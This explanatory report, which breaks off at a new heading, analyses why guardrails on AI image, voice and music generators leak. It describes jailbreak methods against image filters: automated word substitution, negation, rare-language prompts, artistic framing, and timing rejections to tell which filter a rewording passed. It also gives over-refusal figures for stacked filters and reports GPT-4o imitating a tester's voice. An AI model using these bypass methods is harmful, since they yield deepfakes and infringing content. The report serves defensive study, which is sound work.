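# Why safety restrictions on AI image, voice and music generators fail in use

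## What the restrictions cover and what counts as a leak

AI image, voice and music generators turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture, speech or a song. Many also accept a photograph or recording to work from. The companies that offer them forbid certain outputs, such as sexual images of real people, cloned voices and copies of protected songs. They enforce these bans with guardrails, measures meant to stop a generator in public use from producing or showing forbidden content. A leak occurs when forbidden content reaches the user anyway, whether or not the user was looking for it.

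All three media have had leaks. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 pictures from xAI's chatbot Grok and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. Minimal attire can mean ordinary swimwear, so the 53% does not measure how many pictures broke the rules. xAI pledged to improve, but months later sexualised deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) of famous women were still on the platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). OpenAI allows its model GPT-4o to speak only in a few preset voices, but the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes one of OpenAI's own tests in which the model burst out with "No!" and continued in a voice resembling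 the tester's. The music generator Suno bars users from working with other people's songs, but a reporter for The Verge got close imitations of well-known tracks out of it, according to heise online's *Suno*. The reporter, Terrence O'Brien, tried songs including Beyoncé's "Freedom" and Black Sabbath's "Paranoid", according to We Rave You's *Journalist exposes how easy it is to bypass Suno’s copyright safeguards* (2026).

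### Three kinds of restriction

Some bans apply to what a picture or recording contains, regardless of who appears in it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists sexual, hateful, violent, extremist, self-harm, political and abusive material, along with help for wrongdoing. Few of these bans are absolute. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator in ChatGPT, generally allows users to depict violence in art and fiction and to generate hateful symbols in a critical or educational context. A check for forbidden content therefore has to account for context as well as the objects shown.

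Other bans protect a particular person's likeness or voice. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* forbids editing pictures of real people without their explicit consent. OpenAI's *Service Terms* forbid customers from using Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that makes synthetic voices from written descriptions, to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. Both rules depend on consent, which can't be determined from the file itself, so one of two identical portraits can be allowed and the other banned.

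Copyright restrictions protect existing works, so checking for a violation requires something to compare the output with. For GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material, built filters to block outputs containing music, and, in an early trial version, instructed the model not to sing at all. Artistic style is a borderline case because copyright generally covers particular works rather than styles. Even so, OpenAI's March 2025 image generator refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, which the company described as a conservative choice.

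One output can break several rules. A sexual deepfake of an actor is both sexual content and a misuse of the actor's likeness, and a famous song in a cloned singer's voice can infringe the rights of both the singer and the songwriter. A guardrail built to catch one of these violations may miss the other.

### How a prompt becomes an image, speech or a song

A developer trains a generator by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble a very large collection of examples. For image generators, the examples are images paired with text. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* describes a model that was trained on online images and text together and learned how images relate to language and to each other.

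A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, while a numerical encoding of the prompt steers the result towards a matching picture. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces it has already made, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. OpenAI's older DALL·E generators used diffusion. The GPT-4o generator is autoregressive and is built into the chat model, so it can also transform uploaded pictures.

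Speech generators work from a text and a target voice, and a short clip of someone talking can be enough to supply the voice. The conversational model GPT-4o takes in sound directly and handles text, audio and images in a single network, so it predicts the next moment of sound partly from the user's own voice. This helps explain how it could imitate the user by accident. Music generators apply similar methods to a description of a style, lyrics or an uploaded recording.

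Neither method involves checking a list of rules. The provider can inspect the request before generation starts and the output once it exists. It can hold back a picture until the check has finished, but live speech plays while the model is still producing it, so the check has to run at the same time.

### Why the ban depends on added controls

A generator recombines what it has learned. If it can draw a given actor's face and people in underwear, it can probably draw that actor in underwear, even if its training data had no such picture. OpenAI filters graphic sexual images out of its image training data, but concluded that filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. For example, editing a photograph takes the same skill whether or not the person in it consented. The company found that most of the effective work comes after filtering.

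With songs, the generator may have memorised parts of the originals, meaning that it can closely reproduce pieces of its training data. Complete Music Update's *Suno AI’s faulty guardrails mean its ReMi lyric model will spit out* describes simple prompts that returned the lyrics of well-known songs, sometimes in full, over instrumentals unlike the originals. Newton-Rex, in *Suno is a music AI company aiming to generate $120 billion*, also reported close resemblances in melody and chord sequences. Long runs of identical words are hard to explain by chance, but a shared chord sequence is weaker evidence of memorisation because many songs use the same one. According to 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued*, record labels have since sued Suno and its competitor Udio, alleging that both companies copied recordings in bulk and that their products reproduce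 sections of famous songs.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of what a generator would do without its filters. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to provoke violations and generated 3,112 images from them. An automated grader judged that 685 of these, or 22%, broke the rules. The filters caught 658 of the 685. The other 27, or 0.9% of all the images generated, would have reached a user.

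Training can also change what the model itself tends to make. In its "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing, the same product turned many bad requests into harmless pictures, and only 6.7% of its images broke the rules. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found a similar contrast between companies. Google's Nano Banana Pro tended to soften a forbidden request, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocked the request or let through something highly toxic. On a public set of test prompts, Nano Banana Pro's outputs were safe 52% of the time and Seedream's 40%. These rates can be compared with each other, but not reliably with OpenAI's much better results, because the prompts and grading differed.

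### Filters, thresholds and the two kinds of error

An input filter checks the prompt, or an uploaded image or recording, before the generator makes anything. In a trained refusal, the model itself declines the request because its developer trained it to. In many products, a chat model receives the user's message first and can refuse to pass it on to the generator. An output filter checks the finished image or audio, or live audio as it plays.

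Most filters rely on a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a typical one, which returns a score for each category, such as violence or self-harm, and a yes-or-no flag. Someone has to pick a threshold, the score at which the system starts to block content.

Two measures describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. A violation that the classifier misses can become a leak, and an allowed request that it blocks is an over-refusal.

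Suppose 1,000 requests reach a generator that has one input filter and no other guardrail. Fifty ask for forbidden content, and the generator will make whatever gets past the filter. With invented but plausible scores, three thresholds might give these results:

| Block at a score of | Forbidden requests blocked | Leaks | Over-refusals | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36 | 14 | 4 | 72% | 90% |
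| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 30 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 49 | 1 | 147 | 98% | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 prevents nine leaks but adds 26 over-refusals, about three for each leak prevented. Lowering it further to 0.2 prevents four more leaks but adds 117 over-refusals, about 29 for each. Every row uses the same classifier, and reducing both errors together would require a better one.

Precision also depends on how rare violations are. If the same 50 forbidden requests arrived among 10,000, the classifier at 0.5 would still catch 45 of them, but it would wrongly block about 314 allowed requests, so precision would fall from 60% to about 13%. Precision measured on a test set rich in violations is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic.

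Providers make this trade knowingly. When GPT-4o's image generator launched, users could not edit uploaded photographs of children. OpenAI set the classifier that detected such photographs to label doubtful cases as children. On a test set with 1,113 photorealistic images of children, the classifier had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.80, so it missed about 33 children and wrongly labelled about 270 other images as children. Such errors could prevent a young-looking adult from retouching a portrait.

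Adding a guardrail, like lowering a threshold, can reduce unsafe output but also block more permitted requests. On conversations from human testers who were trying to break the rules, the filters alone let through unsafe output 4.5% of the time and refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's trained refusals cut unsafe output to 2.9% but raised over-refusal to 14.4%. The extra over-refusals were mostly of requests close to the limit of what was allowed. On prompts modelled on everyday use, adding the trained refusals made little difference, raising over-refusal from 0.4% to 0.7% and reducing unsafe output from 7.1% to 6.8%.

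The number of leaks depends on how much forbidden material the generator makes as well as on the filters' recall, so high recall does not guarantee fewer leaks. In the ChatGPT Images 2.0 tests, the filters had a recall of 96.1% in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. Leaks still made up nearly the same share of all images, 0.9% and 0.8%, because far fewer forbidden images reached the filters in thinking mode.

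Researchers who attack a system usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield forbidden content. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. If one of ten tries at the same picture works, the rate could be 10% or 100%. The choice of denominator also matters. The 27 missed images are 0.9% of all the images generated and 3.9% of those that broke the rules. When OpenAI later used Images 2.0 as the baseline for its successor, 1.64% of prompts ended in a leak. Neither 0.9% nor 1.64% estimates how often an ordinary user meets a forbidden picture, because OpenAI had written the prompts to provoke violations.

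### Jailbreaks, accidents, gaps in the rules and permissive choices

An objectionable picture or recording can reach a user in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

A jailbreak is a request that someone has worded or arranged so that the guardrails let forbidden content through. O'Brien's imitations of famous songs count as jailbreaks because the reporter prepared the uploads to get past Suno's check. But heise online adds that some lesser-known songs passed with no preparation. In those cases, the check failed without a jailbreak.

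That is an accidental leak, in which the guardrails fail although nobody has tried to get around them. The user may have wanted the content, as with the lesser-known songs, or may not have expected it, as when GPT-4o imitated a tester. OpenAI linked some instances to short, often inaudible messages from users who were coughing or talking in noisy places, such as a car. Attack studies will tend to miss such failures because they test requests meant to defeat a filter.

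A gap in the rules is harder to spot, because every guardrail may be working as designed. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o by running a classifier over a transcript of the user's spoken request. It had not designed this measure for moans, screams or gunshots, though there was some evidence that the model refused to make sound effects in general. If the model had produced a scream, that would not strictly have been a leak, because the restriction covered only speech. A gap in a tool's coverage, by contrast, can cause a leak. The moderation classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers scores hate only in text. If a developer bans hateful images and relies on that classifier alone, a hateful picture that gets through is a leak, because the developer had a rule against it but nothing to enforce the rule.

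Finally, the provider may have decided to allow the content. DALL·E had measures intended to block all pictures of public figures. In March 2025 OpenAI dropped that ban for adults, kept its rules on erotic, violent and hateful depictions, and let public figures opt out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by the company's head of model behavior, defends the change as a move from blanket refusals to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. A realistic picture of a politician that the new rules permit is not evidence that a filter failed, even if one disagrees with the decision. The rules can also change again. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) notes that OpenAI planned and then postponed an "adult mode" that would have permitted erotic conversations. Loosening a rule lowers a provider's count of leaks without improving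 any guardrail, so leak rates from before and after such a change are comparable only if testers apply the same rules to both.

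## The sequence of checks in a deployed image generator

A request to ChatGPT's image generator passes through a series of checks, together called its safety stack. A user sees only a picture or an error message and has to guess which check was responsible. To find out, researchers reverse-engineered the filters on OpenAI's older DALL·E. OpenAI's system cards give the order of the checks and some of their failure rates. The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has enough detail to follow one request through the whole stack.

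### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour and asks for a realistic picture of police arresting the neighbour. OpenAI tests whether its safeguards protect against fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, so the checks should stop this request.

Before the request reaches the generator, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it appears to break them. OpenAI calls this an upstream refusal. The request may include a motive that the finished picture wouldn't show, such as wanting to get the neighbour fired. But the language model has to predict what the generator will draw, and the same few words could produce a silly cartoon or a convincing forgery.

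If the request gets through, a safety reasoning model checks everything sent to the generator. OpenAI trained it to reason about the intent behind a prompt and about the content policies. It takes both text and images as input, so at this stage the system can check the photograph and the instruction together. The photograph is an ordinary portrait and the instruction alone could describe a film scene, but together they amount to faking a real person's arrest.

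The text at this step can also differ from what the user typed. In the thinking mode that OpenAI introduced with Images 2.0, the system can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a picture informed by research, so the generator may receive details the user didn't provide.

The generator comes next, and it affects safety without approving or refusing requests. Thinking mode turns bad requests into harmless pictures, an approach OpenAI calls safe completions. The user might get a street scene with police officers and nobody recognisable in it. Google's Nano Banana Pro, as noted above, also tends to soften requests.

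Finally, the safety reasoning model examines the finished image before the user sees it. Only this check covers what the generator actually drew, which may include nudity that nobody asked for or a passage of text.

Image generators can now write legible text, which creates a separate hazard. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts for images such as infographics about making biotoxins, and a bioweapons expert judged that some of the results could help a novice. The company then wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, which the safety reasoning model applies to every input and output. In a test on 772 images, the model's recall and precision were comparable to those of OpenAI's equivalent system for text, though the company published neither figure. OpenAI later tested Images 2.5 by giving it biology questions and grading the answers it wrote in its pictures. The results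 fell below the company's threshold for high biological capability, but OpenAI kept the extra checks as a precaution.

The finished image still can't show whether the neighbour agreed to the picture as a joke, and a check on one request can't show what else the same person has asked for. OpenAI therefore also monitors use afterwards. For biological misuse, it combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. A suspension comes too late to stop the first picture that gets past the checks, but it may prevent later ones.

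### How the stack changed from GPT-4o to Images 2.6

The order of the checks has changed less than the models that carry them out. The system has included text and image classifiers since OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation in March 2025. The generator was the bigger novelty at that point. OpenAI said it could transform uploaded pictures and reliably put text into new ones, and both abilities gave the filters more to check.

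By the release of Images 2.0 in April 2026, classifiers checked requests before generation, and the safety reasoning model checked inputs and outputs. OpenAI had also moved from judging outputs against a list of forbidden categories towards estimating their risk of real harm. A Nazi flag in a picture for a history lesson might count as a violation under the older method but not under the newer one. A fall in the leak rate between 2025 and 2026 would therefore not by itself show that the filters had improved.

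The Images 2.5 card describes policy checks by a language model in place of the early classifiers and lists the combined analysis of uploads and prompts as a separate protection. It also adds prompt intent to the factors the safety reasoning model considers. Some of these differences may only reflect a fuller description of the same system. But the attention to edits fits the product, because Images 2.5 preserves more of the original picture when it changes the setting or style, which makes a fake of a real person more convincing.

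The current version is Images 2.6, from November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), this version can make short GIF animations, and people now create four billion images a week with the company's tools. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. The detailed results below come from tests of its predecessors, Images 2.0 and 2.5.

Animation complicates the output check because a sequence of frames can depict an act that no single frame makes clear. The *Sora 2 System Card*, for OpenAI's video generator, describes safety models that check video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. A written description can cover what happens between one frame and the next.

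### How often Images 2.5 let forbidden pictures through

For the Images 2.5 evaluation, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks. It ran them through the two models in the release, Sunburst and Flare, and through Images 2.0 for comparison. An automated system sorted each result into one of three outcomes: a safe image, a block with no image shown, or an unsafe image that would have reached the user. The table gives the results for Sunburst. The last column, calculated from the others, gives unsafe images as a share of blocks and unsafe images combined.

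| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Shown, as a share of cases without a safe image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
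| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |

At these rates, 1,000 sexual prompts would lead to 104 safe images, 891 blocks and about 5 leaks. The same number of prompts about wrongdoing would lead to 869 safe images, 102 blocks and about 29 leaks. Wrongdoing would therefore produce more than five times as many leaks, although it looks like the easier category if one counts only safe images. When a prompt about wrongdoing did not lead to a safe image, the user would see an unsafe one 22% of the time.

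A plausible reason is that nudity is visible in the picture, while a diagram that helps someone commit a crime can look like any other diagram. The filter has to identify what the diagram is for. The automated grader has the same problem, so its labels may also be less reliable in this category.

The last column approximates how often the filters miss a violation. Some blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures if let through. If so, the filters stopped fewer real violations than the number of blocks suggests, and their true miss rate is higher than 4.7%.

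The overall leak rate was 1.09% for Sunburst, 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of the differences was statistically significant, either overall or within a category, and many rest on only a few images. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but the smallest set that fits the percentages for sexual content has 193, with one leak from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0. OpenAI's statistical test counts only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. If Sunburst's one leak came from a prompt that also defeated Images 2.0, the two models differed on three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour. If the models were equally likely to leak, all three prompts would favour the same model a quarter of the time. For extremism, the smallest set that fits has 39 prompts, so the fall from 2.56% to zero could be a single image.

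The evidence that the mix of safe images and blocks changed is stronger. Sunburst produced safe images for 77.0% of the prompts, up from 75.2% for Images 2.0, and the share of prompts blocked fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. Both changes were statistically significant, but OpenAI did not adjust for the many comparisons it made, some of which will appear significant by chance. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, while people trying to get around the checks can adapt theirs.

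### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Unlike the Images 2.5 results, OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 cover each check separately, so they show how much a second filter adds. Of the 685 forbidden images from standard mode, the image filter caught 598 (87.3%) and the prompt filter caught 529 (77.2%). Most of the catches overlapped, but the prompt filter caught 60 images that the image filter missed. Using both filters instead of the image filter alone would have reduced the number of images that got through from 87 to 27.

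One might try to predict that result from the separate miss rates. The image filter missed 12.7% of the forbidden images and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. Multiplying the two gives 2.9%, or about 20 images, which is fewer than the actual 27. Multiplication is valid only if the filters fail independently, meaning that the prompt filter does just as well on the images that the image filter missed as it does on the rest. The formula that always holds is:

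P(both miss) = P(image filter misses) × P(prompt filter misses, given that the image filter missed)

Of the 87 images that got past the image filter, the prompt filter missed 27, or 31%, compared with its usual 22.8%. Multiplying 12.7% by 31% gives 3.9%, which matches the measured result.

That is a fairly small departure from independence, and chance could nearly account for it. In thinking mode, the filters would miss 56 of 464 forbidden images if they failed independently, and they missed 58. They probably fail on different cases because they work from different evidence. An indirectly worded prompt can still produce an explicit picture, and a prompt with an obvious purpose can produce one that looks innocent.

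The result would be much worse if someone found requests that defeat every filter at once. Imagine a stack in which each filter misses 20% of forbidden requests. In one version the filters fail independently. In the other, 5% of forbidden requests take a form that no filter recognises, and the filters fail independently on the rest, at a rate that keeps each filter's overall miss rate at 20%. These figures are invented:

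| Number of filters | Missed by all, if failures are independent | Missed by all, with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |

Testing each filter on its own would show the same 20% miss rate in both versions. With four filters, however, the stack with the blind spot misses requests about 30 times as often, and adding more filters with the same blind spot can't bring its miss rate below 5%. Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose requests at random. A person who keeps rewording a request until it works is searching for the shared blind spot, and once they find it, most of their later requests may fall inside it.

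The checks in OpenAI's stack could share a blind spot in several ways. The same safety reasoning model checks the inputs and the finished picture, so if it misreads a symbol in an uploaded photograph, it may well misread the symbol again in the output. All the checks also enforce the company's policies, so a harm the policies leave out will get past them all.

The generator and the filters also overlap in which requests they stop. In thinking mode, the generator made far fewer forbidden images, but the filters missed a larger share of them. They missed 58 of 464, compared with the 18 expected at a miss rate of 3.9%. The prompt filter's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, and the image filter's fell from 87.3% to 76.9%. The most likely explanation is that thinking mode led the generator to produce harmless pictures for the blatant requests, which the filters would mostly have caught anyway, so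 the forbidden images that remained came from subtler requests. A provider therefore cannot assume that a filter will have the same recall with a different generator.

Blind spots can also affect the measurement. OpenAI ran the grader for Images 2.0 ten times on each picture and took the consensus, which evens out random errors but doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes consistently on a certain kind of picture. If both the filters and the grader misclassify a forbidden image as harmless, it is counted as safe, so the true number of leaks could be higher than the published one.

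### What the extra checks cost

A forbidden request leaks only if every filter misses it, but one mistaken filter is enough to cause an over-refusal. As a provider adds filters, the share of allowed requests blocked therefore rises to nearly the sum of the filters' individual rates of wrongful blocking. For example, three filters that each wrongly block 3% of allowed requests, independently of one another, together block 8.7%.

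OpenAI tested the March 2025 GPT-4o image generator with its filters alone and with the chat model's trained refusals added. Adding the refusals reduced unsafe output from 3.1% to 2.5%, but increased over-refusal, the rejection of acceptable requests, from 10.1% to 17.0%.

For every 1,000 cases scored on each measure, the change prevented 6 unsafe outputs and caused 69 wrongful refusals, or about 11 refusals for each unsafe output prevented. In the two tests described earlier, that ratio was about five for the human testers' conversations and about one for the everyday prompts. The ratio for the same guardrail therefore varied more than tenfold depending on the requests used to test it. To decide whether preventing the unsafe outputs justifies the refusals, a provider would need to know how much of its traffic resembles each test.

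OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report over-refusal, so they can't show whether this trade-off has improved since 2025. The headline result for Images 2.0 was that 99.1% of outputs were safe, but OpenAI counted an output as safe if the grader found it harmless or a filter blocked it. A stack that blocked every request would therefore score 100%. The Images 2.5 results are more informative because they separate safe images from blocks. Still, every prompt in that test was an attempt to get a forbidden picture, so the results don't show how the stack handles ordinary requests.

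At four billion images a week, even rare errors add up. Using invented rates for illustration, if one image in a million were a leak, there would be 4,000 leaks a week. If one allowed request were wrongly blocked for every thousand images delivered, there would be four million such blocks a week.

Some complaints suggest that over-refusal continues, and that it varies between products built on the same model. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that the company's API rejected image requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT, even with moderation set to low. The developer had asked for six images and received none. This is a single account, and the developer could not tell whether the model was producing bad pictures or the moderation was stricter than in ChatGPT. The developer also reports that the API sometimes returns fewer images than requested without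 giving a reason. An outside tester who counts only error messages would miss these cases.

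## Requests that the filter and the generator understand differently

An input filter and an image generator are usually separate models. Developers train the filter to sort requests into allowed and forbidden, and the generator to match pictures to words. Neither kind of training ensures that the two models interpret a prompt the same way. If the filter classifies a prompt as harmless but the generator draws something forbidden from it, only the output filter can still block the image.

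Filters and generators often handle the same prompt differently because they represent language differently. The simplest filters look for words on a list. A generator's text encoder converts the whole prompt into a long series of numbers, called an embedding, and prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A prompt with no listed words can therefore produce nearly the same picture as one the filter would block. Music generators have a similar problem, because respelled lyrics can get past a text filter and still sound the same when sung.

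An attacker needs a prompt that passes every filter and makes the generator draw the forbidden picture. These aims conflict because a vaguer prompt passes more easily but may produce a harmless picture. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* that a rewording that gets past one filter can expose the request to another. For example, a prompt without explicit words may pass the text filter but produce a picture that the image filter easily recognises.

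### What response times revealed about DALL·E

OpenAI did not publish the design of the filters on DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, its image generators before GPT-4o. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) worked out much of it by timing the responses. A check on the prompt can reject a request almost at once, but a check on the picture can't run until the picture is finished, so the delay before a rejection indicates how far the request got.

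For DALL·E 2, the researchers picked 25 words and names that it always rejected, including the names of political leaders, and made a misspelled copy of each. DALL·E 2 rejected the originals within a quarter of a second. It also rejected the misspelled copies, but more slowly and with more variation in timing. The most likely explanation is that a word list stops exact matches, and a slower check then catches what the list misses. The researchers suspect that the slower check compared the prompt's embedding with embeddings of known harmful content.

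DALL·E 3 took at least 1.07 seconds to reject a prompt, while DALL·E 2 could do it in under 0.14 seconds. Villa and colleagues concluded that a language model was probably rewriting the prompt before it reached the first filter. The same prompt could also fail once and then succeed, which a language model's varying output could explain but a fixed word list could not. Most rejections came within five seconds, but a small cluster came at about 12.5 seconds, just after successful requests usually finished, which suggests that a filter was checking the completed pictures.

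Because of a flaw, ChatGPT's website sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser without displaying it, so the researchers could time the rewriting and the drawing separately. In 362 requests with harmless prompts, a cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with five errors. Of 40 error messages the researchers then collected, those that cited the content policy tended to come early, while vaguer ones about a problem with image generation all came after the cutoff. The vaguer messages were probably undisclosed rejections by the image filter. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI in October 2024, and the company acknowledged it three days later.

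The timing is good evidence for the order of the checks but weaker evidence for how each one worked. It could also help an attacker, because a longer wait before a rejection suggests that the latest rewording got past one more filter. Adding random delays would not fix this, because an attacker can repeat a request and look at the shortest waits. Villa and colleagues propose making each rejection take as long as a randomly chosen successful request. They also suggest storing rejected prompts for a while and refusing repeats immediately.

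### From a word list to a rewriting model

The language model in DALL·E 3 expanded short prompts into detailed descriptions, which improved the pictures, and also acted as a filter. The researchers got it to reveal what appeared to be its instructions. According to these, it was supposed to replace public figures with people of similar build who didn't look like them, describe recent artists' styles without naming the artists, and turn copyrighted characters into different ones. A language model can make up such instructions, so the researchers asked repeatedly and compared the answers.

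Rewriting made harmful prompts milder even when the model didn't refuse them. Villa and colleagues scored prompts before and after rewriting with OpenAI's public moderation classifier. For the 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, the median score for harmful content fell by 84%. A user who asks for a gruesome scene might therefore get a sad one.

The newer system, DALL·E 3, was more lenient than DALL·E 2 on some prompts. The researchers sent 84 prompts to both versions. DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted and accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 rejected. They then took 100 of the most harmful rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had turned into pictures and gave them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. Keeping the old filter behind the new rewriting model would have stopped those 23, though it would probably have blocked some legitimate requests too.

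### Negation and rarely used languages

Image generators learn from captions, which seldom mention what a picture lacks. An encoder trained on captions may therefore give "a street with no bicycles" nearly the same embedding as "a street with bicycles". Language models handle the word "no" much better.

Because of this difference, DALL·E 3 could draw a public figure whom the prompt named only to exclude. The rewriting model correctly treated the prompt as not requesting that person and left the name in. The negation then had little effect on the image model, which drew the person. Villa and colleagues measured a similarity of 95.6% between the embeddings of one such prompt and its positive counterpart. They used a publicly available encoder, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't show exactly what happened inside DALL·E 3. They illustrate the attack with two examples and give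 no success rate.

In this case the filter interpreted the prompt more accurately than the generator did. A filter even better at English would have made the same mistake unless it could also predict how the generator would misinterpret the prompt.

For languages with little text online, the weakness was in the filter. Developers do most safety training in English, and its effects carry over poorly to these languages. Villa and colleagues combined 42 harmful prompts with 27 languages and three introductory phrasings, for a total of 3,402 prompts. DALL·E 3 accepted prompts in some of the rarer languages much more often than prompts in English. One of these languages yielded more than 2.3 times as many harmful images as English and another 1.4 times as many, though others showed no such effect. These ratios are based on small numbers, with only 126 prompts per language. The rewriting model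 evidently interpreted the requests well enough to pass on their meaning, but softened them less consistently. The researchers suggest translating prompts into English before checking them.

OpenAI scheduled DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). The GPT-4o generator had already replaced them in ChatGPT, and the Images series followed. Because the GPT-4o generator is built into the chat model, it probably handles negation better than a separate encoder trained on captions. But the safety models around it are still separate, and their interpretations can differ from the generator's in other ways.

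### Automated searches for a wording

SneakyPrompt, an attack program that Yuchen Yang and colleagues presented in 2024, exploited the encoder by replacing sensitive words with apparently unrelated text whose embedding was close to that of the original. The text filter did not flag the new text, but the generator received almost the same instructions. The program learned from repeated attempts which substitutions worked, and it got past DALL·E 2's filters 57% of the time.

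It did far worse against later systems. In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested it on DALL·E 3 and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, an openly available generator that they combined with public safety filters. They compared it with their own program, also called JANUS, using 200 sexual or otherwise explicit prompts written by people. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of eight images was explicit and passed the image filter.

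| Attack and target | Prompts that passed the text filter | Of those, prompts that also beat the image filter | Reported overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 34.0% | 31.0% | 11.2% |
| JANUS, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3% | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| SneakyPrompt, DALL·E 3 | 8.2% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| JANUS, DALL·E 3 | 13.0% | 12.6% | 3.4% |

JANUS starts with a forbidden prompt and a copy of it without the explicit words. It produces variants of both, submits them, and adjusts the mix according to which ones pass the filters and how explicit the pictures are. When the researchers fixed the mix in advance, variants close to the clean copy usually passed more often than those close to the original, but gave tamer pictures.

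On Stable Diffusion, the text filter was the main failure, because it let through 94% of the prompts. The image filter still stopped more than half of those, even though it had eight chances to miss each one. DALL·E 3's text checks stopped 87% of the prompts. The overall rate for JANUS on DALL·E 3 was low. The reported figure is 3.4%, but it should be the product of the two preceding columns, which is 1.6%.

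SneakyPrompt's substitutes worked because they suited a particular encoder, so its decline may be due to DALL·E 3's rewriting model changing them before they reached the image model. A filter designed for ordinary language may also flag nonsense words. The size of the decline is uncertain because Wen and colleagues recorded success rates of 21% to 26% for SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3, using different prompts and a different test of success.

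### Harmless framing

People often don't need a program to find wording that gets past a filter. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) wrote ordinary prompts that placed restricted content in a harmless-looking context. Some presented it as art or education, and others hid it in a long description of fashion or put a threatening detail in an innocent story. The most successful kind replaced sensitive terms with descriptions of harmless materials.

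The researchers made 150 attempts with each of five kinds of prompt on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. Success rates ranged from 49% to 74%, and the same kind of prompt succeeded most often on all four. This suggests that the products share a weakness, although the companies developed them separately. The exact rates may be unreliable, because four of the 20 published figures are impossible for 150 attempts that each either succeed or fail. For example, one published rate is 63.00%, but 94 successes would give 62.67% and 95 would give 63.33%.

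Mustafa and colleagues attribute the success of artistic and educational framings to a weakness in the check on the prompt's meaning. A word list would catch little in these prompts, and a classifier trained to allow paintings and medical diagrams may take the context as a sign that the request is safe. This explanation is an inference from a typical design, because the companies don't disclose how their filters work. The output filter must also have let the pictures through, perhaps because it makes the same allowance for art.

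Some of these results may not be leaks, because the researchers judged success with existing safety classifiers and their own inspection, and a company's rules may allow a nude sculpture or an anatomical poster. The findings are more worrying when the framing changes only the prompt and not the image. A realistic sexual image of an identifiable person is still unacceptable if the prompt describes it as art.

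These attacks also succeed more often with repeated attempts. On an older Stable Diffusion model, the best framing succeeded 52% of the time with one image per prompt and 72% with four. Returning several images for each request therefore increases the chance that the provider's output filter will make a mistake on at least one.

### Intent spread over several requests

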